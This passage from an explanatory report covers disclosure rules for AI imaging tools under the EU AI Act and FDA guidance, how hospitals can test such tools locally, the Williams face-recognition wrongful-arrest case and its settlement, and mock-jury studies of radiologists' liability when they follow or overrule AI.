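Tools already on sale by the relevant date are exempt until their makers significantly change the design. If a maker has sold one unit of a model by then, it can go on selling that model unchanged. An X-ray tool from 2023 could stay on the market for years without meeting Article 13. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. That deadline clearly applies to police forces, but it is less clear whether it applies to public hospitals.

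The amendments also let the Commission limit some duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, for products covered by sector laws that give equivalent protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The high-risk rules often won't apply to factory inspection software, because software used only for quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component. An example would be a tool that looks for scratches on phone cases.

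The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems may never apply directly to medical devices. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would move these devices to another part of the Act. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that very few of the Act's provisions would then apply to them. Gleiss Lutz, another law firm, notes that the Commission would still have to take the high-risk requirements into account. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the proposal. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

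Hogan Lovells argues that the change would not amount to deregulation, and makers would still have to meet the device rules, which already require instructions for use. But a hospital buying an X-ray tool today cannot assume it will receive the information listed in Article 13.

### Why image-reading software stays a device in the United States

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let health professionals review the basis for its recommendations themselves, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. For example, a program that warns of a drug interaction and cites the published guideline can qualify. The exemption excludes any software intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, so a program that marks nodules on X-rays cannot qualify even if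 it explains the basis for each mark.

The distinction makes some sense given the experiments on explanations. A doctor can look up a guideline and check whether it fits her patient, but she can rarely use a heat map to verify a diagnosis. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026 and relaxed its approach to some other software, but it cannot use guidance to remove an exclusion that Congress wrote into the law.

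The FDA can therefore set conditions on what makers tell users. Under the regulation mentioned earlier, makers of one class of image-analysis software must disclose possible failures and test results, and must also state which patients and equipment the software is for, how radiologists should read with it and what training they need. FDA guidance, unlike the regulation, is not binding, but a January 2025 draft recommends that makers of AI devices also describe their training data, results for subgroups and known limitations, for example in a short summary called a model card.

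A separate federal rule required certified health-record software, from 2025, to show users how the developer had tested any predictive tool supplied with the software. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping the rule's model-card requirement. Even unchanged, the rule would not cover most image-reading tools, because hospitals usually buy these separately and run them in the radiology department's own software.

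### Facts for choosing a tool and facts for reading one image

Most of these duties help a hospital choosing a tool more than a radiologist reading a single film. Accuracy figures for each scanner and patient group can show a hospital which tool suits it, and in the market experiment by Erlei and colleagues, accuracy labels steered people towards better tools.

The probability that a positive result is correct depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a tool's instructions accurately give its sensitivity and specificity as 90% each. In an emergency department where 10% of patients have the disease, half of the positive results are correct. In a screening clinic where 1% have it, only about 8% of the positive results are correct. The maker cannot print one probability that holds for both settings, though a hospital could work out its own.

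Even the hospital's own figure is an average, and no document can account for what the radiologist has already noticed in a particular image. Information about a single case has to appear on the screen, for example as a score checked against local results or a warning that the image is unlike those the model was trained on. Article 13 requires outputs to be interpretable, which could encourage such displays, but it does not prescribe any. None of the 14 audited products came with a published analysis of how certain its predictions were, so many makers would have to do that analysis first.

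### Testing a tool on the hospital's own images

A hospital can test a tool itself instead of relying on the maker's documents. It can use two public registers to draw up a shortlist. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Radiology*, the Health AI Register lists CE-marked products and AI Central lists those cleared by the FDA. The hospital can then run each shortlisted tool on old images whose diagnoses it has confirmed, and count the errors by scanner and patient group.

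Most of the work is establishing the correct answer for each image. If a tool's sensitivity is about 90%, measuring it to within 5 percentage points takes about 138 images with the disease (1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05²). The table shows what this could cost if two experts read every image at $10 a reading, the price Agarwal and colleagues assumed for a radiologist.

| How the hospital picks images | Images needed | Expert readings | Cost |
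|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive patients, 5% with the disease | 2,760 | 5,520 | $55,200 |
| From the archive, half with the disease | 276 | 552 | $5,520 |

These figures are illustrative and leave out licence fees, computer work and privacy approvals. Testing two makes of scanner to the same precision would double the figures. A hospital that accepts a margin of error of 10 percentage points needs only about 35 images with the disease, which is enough to identify a very poor tool but not to choose between two good ones.

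If the hospital uses the cheaper method and finds its positive images by searching old reports, it will mostly find disease that its radiologists noticed. Cases they missed, where a tool could help most, will be absent or wrongly labelled as normal. Later CT scans or biopsies can reveal some of these missed cases. The hospital must also adjust the results for how common the disease really is among its patients.

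Tests on archive images also cannot detect practical problems, such as the poor lighting and slow connections that troubled the Thai clinics. To find such problems, *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Fahad, Sadib and colleagues, 2026) recommends silent trials, in which the software analyses new patients' images but staff do not see its predictions. The review is rough, and its published text still contains an editing note about unchecked search counts, but the recommendation is sound. Testing by group can reveal differences in accuracy. In one of the 24 studies the review covers, a program that outlines skin lesions matched the reference outlines with a score of 0.904 on light skin and 0.744 on dark skin, where 1 is a perfect match.

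A silent trial measures only the software. To learn how its staff respond, the hospital could then show the predictions for a random half of the images and compare how often radiologists are right with and without them. It would make this comparison separately for the tool's right and wrong predictions. A good tool is rarely wrong, so a single department might need many months to collect enough wrong predictions.

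Small clinics can seldom afford any of this, but several could share a test if they use the same equipment and see similar patients. They would need to repeat it after updating the software or changing scanners. Published results are a poor substitute for repeating the test, because Fehr and colleagues could not tell whether the information they found described the latest version of each product.

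Buyers should also ask for the tool's raw scores during the test. Without them, a hospital can measure the errors at the maker's cut-off but cannot look for a better one, as happened with the eight-finding X-ray tool.

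## Wrongful arrests and liability: case reports and mock-jury studies

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home on suspicion of stealing watches, after a face-recognition search wrongly suggested his photograph. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* describes this as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest of its kind. Because Williams sued, the court papers record what most of the people who handled the match knew.

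The two fullest accounts come from Williams's side. *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (King, 2023) gives the technical history, and Williams's lawyers paid King for it. The lawyers, some of them from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), made their allegations in the *First Amended Complaint* (ACLU, 2023). The city settled without admitting liability, so no trial tested the disputed details.

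### From a blurred video to a name

The thief took five watches from a shop in October 2018. The security camera filmed him from an angle and in poor light, and he was wearing a baseball cap. Five months later, Detroit police sent three still images to the Michigan State Police, where an analyst cropped one and ran the search. King estimates that the thief's eyes were 17 to 20 pixels apart in that image. Vendors had told him that some software could work with 35 pixels between the eyes if the picture was otherwise nearly ideal.

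The software compared the face with about 49 million photographs, including driving licences and arrest photos. According to the UK's measurement institute, NPL (2025), such systems generally have one setting for how many top matches to return and another for how similar a photograph must be to count as a match. The Michigan system seems to have had no effective similarity cut-off. Its two algorithms each returned 243 candidates, and if the thief's photograph was not in the database, all 486 were wrong. Lookalikes are inevitable in a database of this size, since even one close resemblance per million photographs would produce about 49.

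Williams was ninth on one algorithm's list and absent from the other's. The listed photograph came from an expired licence. Neither algorithm returned his current licence photograph, which was also in the database. An FBI system given the same image as the two algorithms returned no candidates.

The analyst chose Williams by eye, without using the similarity scores on her screen. She rated the image of the thief "poor", and her notes show that eight of the 13 facial features on her form were at least partly out of view. Her supervisor received only that image and the photograph of Williams, and approved the match four minutes later.

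### What the detective knew and did not check

The report Detroit police received carried a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification or probable cause, the level of evidence US police need for an arrest. According to the ACLU complaint, the report left out the similarity score and the other candidates, and Detroit police did not ask for them.

King points out that nobody can tell which facial features such a network relies on. But an explanation of the network would probably have helped the detective less than basic facts about the search, for example that Williams ranked ninth, that the second algorithm did not list him and that the FBI system returned no results.

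The complaint also lists ordinary checks that the detective skipped. He did not find out where Williams was at the time of the theft; Williams was on his way home from work outside Detroit. A salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but the shop did not want its staff to appear in court, and no eyewitness looked at a lineup. Police also had a licence plate from other thefts that the detective linked to the same thief, and the plate had no connection to Williams.

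Instead, the detective showed six photographs to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on the same video. She already knew about the face-recognition match, according to the complaint, and she held a still from the video while she chose Williams. The warrant request stated that face recognition "came back with a hit" and that she had identified him, but omitted that she had not witnessed the theft. Williams spent about 30 hours in jail, and the charges were later dropped.

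The judgments of the algorithm, the analyst, the supervisor and the contractor seemed to confirm one another, but all four came from the same poor video. The same overlap problem misleads a radiologist who counts an AI's score as independent evidence. A real eyewitness would have solved only part of this problem. The psychologist Gary Wells, quoted in Biometric Update's *Black woman matched by facial recognition alleges police misconduct in lawsuit*, says that a large enough database will always contain someone who looks like the suspect, and that witnesses usually assume the right person is in the lineup.

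Suppose a suspect has a 5% chance of being guilty, and witnesses pick the real culprit 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, being picked raises the chance that the suspect is guilty to 24%. If the suspect is in the lineup because a computer found that he resembles the culprit, witnesses might pick him 40% of the time even if he is innocent, and being picked would then raise the chance to only 7%.

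### The settlement and the objections to it

Detroit paid Williams $300,000, according to White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. The other terms appear in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), which the court can enforce for four years:

- Police may not request a warrant or make an arrest on the strength of a match, or of a match plus a lineup. They need independent, reliable evidence.
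- They need such evidence even to hold a lineup, and they may not tell the witness about the match or use the photograph that the software found.
- They may use face recognition only for certain violent crimes and home invasions.
- The paperwork must describe any flaws in the image and state how many other photographs of the same person are in the database. Prosecutors must receive it if they bring charges.
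- The department must audit arrests and warrants that followed a match between 2017 and 2023.

Several of these rules address failures in Williams's case. The rule about other photographs would have drawn attention to his current licence, and the rule on types of crime would have prohibited the search. According to the complaint, Detroit had already banned face recognition for non-violent thefts by the time officers arrested Williams, but they carried out the older warrant anyway. The settlement therefore also applies the new rules to active investigations covered by the audit.

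The main objection to rules like these is that they treat a match as a harmless starting point. Wessler (2024), in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, argues that the extra steps police take after a warning can make an unreliable result worse, as a lineup did here by adding unwarranted confidence. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls the new policies the best in the nation but any police use of the technology "deeply problematic". A ban would prevent such arrests but would also give up correct leads, and case reports of wrongful arrests do not show how many there are.

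### How many cases are known

Counts of known wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in the United States differ by source. In April 2024, Wessler knew of at least seven. A Washington Post count summarised in the OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) reached at least eight, and ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* lists one new case and at least 13 others. Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives "at least nine" as of March 2026, while Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* described Robert Dillon's case as the fifteenth in June 2026.

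New lawsuits resemble the Williams case in some ways. US marshals arrested a Tennessee woman at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting, and she is now suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). She alleges that police treated the facial recognition match as probable cause without other evidence, according to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026).

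In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let a similar suit go ahead. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that he ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to give the detective the immunity that often protects officers from such suits. According to the plaintiff, the police department's policy already treated matches only as leads, so a written rule had again not prevented the arrest.

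Cases like these prove that a wrong match can lead to an arrest, and they show which safeguards failed. They cannot show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many searches and arrests the 15 or so cases come from, and police often do not have to disclose that they used the software. People with a solid alibi are also more likely to clear their names, which makes their cases more likely to become known. The New York police dispute that they have made any false arrests based on matches, according to Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics*.

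The same article reports that nine of the ten people in the cases publicised by August 2025 were Black. King cites US government tests in which false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten to more than a hundred, which may partly explain the disparity. But it is impossible to tell from these cases alone how much of it comes from the software's errors and how much from differences in whom police search for and arrest. Detroit's audit could provide a better count of wrongful arrests in that city, though its criterion is a lack of independent evidence, and some of the people arrested without such evidence may have been guilty.

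### What mock jurors think of a radiologist who overrules the AI

Police officers face lawsuits for acting on a wrong prediction, whereas radiologists mostly face them for missing a disease, which gives radiologists a reason to follow a tool's warnings. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an experiment on this that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025.

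More than 1,300 members of the public read about two radiologists on trial, one for missing a brain bleed and one for missing lung cancer. Researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions (Garris, 2025, *Fault Lines*). One version did not mention AI. In the other four, the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned its error rates. The table gives results for the brain bleed.

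| What the AI did | What jurors learned about its errors | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 56% |
| Missed the bleed too | Nothing | 50% |
| Missed the bleed too | How often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| Found the bleed | Nothing | 73% |

If the five groups were equal in size, each had about 260 people. The difference between 56% and 50% could then be due to chance, but the rise to 73% is too large to be plausibly explained that way. The radiologist's defence gained little measurable protection when the AI agreed with her and suffered considerably when it disagreed. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

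Telling jurors the AI's error rates also made them less severe when the AI had disagreed with the radiologist, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. Bernstein told Garris that people may assume AI is "magic" and always right.

The participants each read a short description, without a trial, opposing experts or discussion among jurors. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* also notes that most malpractice suits in radiology never reach trial. The results could still matter, since lawyers settling a case have reason to consider what a jury would decide.

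### The same treatment, with and without the AI's approval

An earlier line of experiments concerned treatment rather than images. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice and then harmed the patient. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and extended it to Germany. The AI recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, and participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7.

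Tacconelli and colleagues stress that accepting standard advice looked more reasonable than rejecting it. But a doctor who rejects standard advice also gives a nonstandard dose, so this comparison mixes the doctor's response to the advice with the choice of dose. Sorting the US averages by the dose the patient received separates the two.

| Dose given | Doctor followed the AI | Doctor overruled the AI |
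|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Doctors scored 0.42 points higher when they followed the AI, whichever dose they gave. They scored another 0.29 points higher when they gave the standard dose, whether or not they followed the AI. US participants therefore judged the same treatment more favorably when it matched the AI's advice, even though the patient was harmed in every case.

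The German results are less uniform. Following the AI made a measurable difference only for the nonstandard dose among 248 physicians, who stood in for the experts German courts appoint, and only for the standard dose among laypeople. All the results are based on one fictional cancer patient, so they support the direction of the US finding more than its size.

### Why a user can be blamed either way

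A radiologist who cannot inspect a prediction must decide whether to follow it before anyone knows if it is right. About half of mock jurors hold her responsible for a missed bleed if she accepted a wrong "normal" prediction, compared with almost three-quarters if she dismissed a correct warning.

The two risks do not cancel out. Suppose a tool flags 100 scans and 80 of the flags are false alarms. Correctly dismissing those 80 does not help a radiologist in court, because those patients have no reason to sue. A jury would hear only about a flag she was wrong to dismiss. By then the abnormality looks obvious, and *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes a radiologist who found it hard to convince jurors that a trained specialist should be excused for missing something the jurors can see themselves.

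Ordering a follow-up after every flag is therefore the safest choice legally, even though it means 80 unneeded examinations. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about this kind of defensive medicine. In an experiment, it would count as over-reliance. But better explanations or more accurate beliefs about the tool might not prevent it, because the radiologist may already know that the flag is probably false.

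### Proposed remedies in medicine

Telling jurors the tool's error rates is easy and worked in the experiment, but the maker's figures may not hold for the hospital in question. The rates can also hurt the radiologist, because dismissing a flag looks reckless if only one in 20 flags is false, though it sounds reasonable if four in five are.

Another proposal is to have radiologists read each scan before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up experiment in which 282 people judged a fictional radiologist who again missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of participants blamed her when she had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when she had looked twice. The second reading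 takes time, which reduces one of the tool's main benefits. The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so hospitals that adopt the second reading for legal reasons would still need to check whether it prevents errors.

Hospitals could also delete the AI's results, the option Bernstein and colleagues tested on radiologists, but they would lose their record of the tool's mistakes.

Bettelheim reports that the American Medical Association has called for laws that shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients, and that require AI companies to carry insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. People tend to hold physicians more liable than the companies, hospitals or regulators, according to Johns Hopkins University research that he cites.

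A shield could leave injured patients with nobody to sue unless the companies become liable. If the shield protected only doctors who followed wrong advice, following the AI would become even safer legally, while overruling it would remain as risky. To avoid adding to over-reliance, the shield would also have to protect doctors who had good reasons to reject a prediction that turned out to be right.
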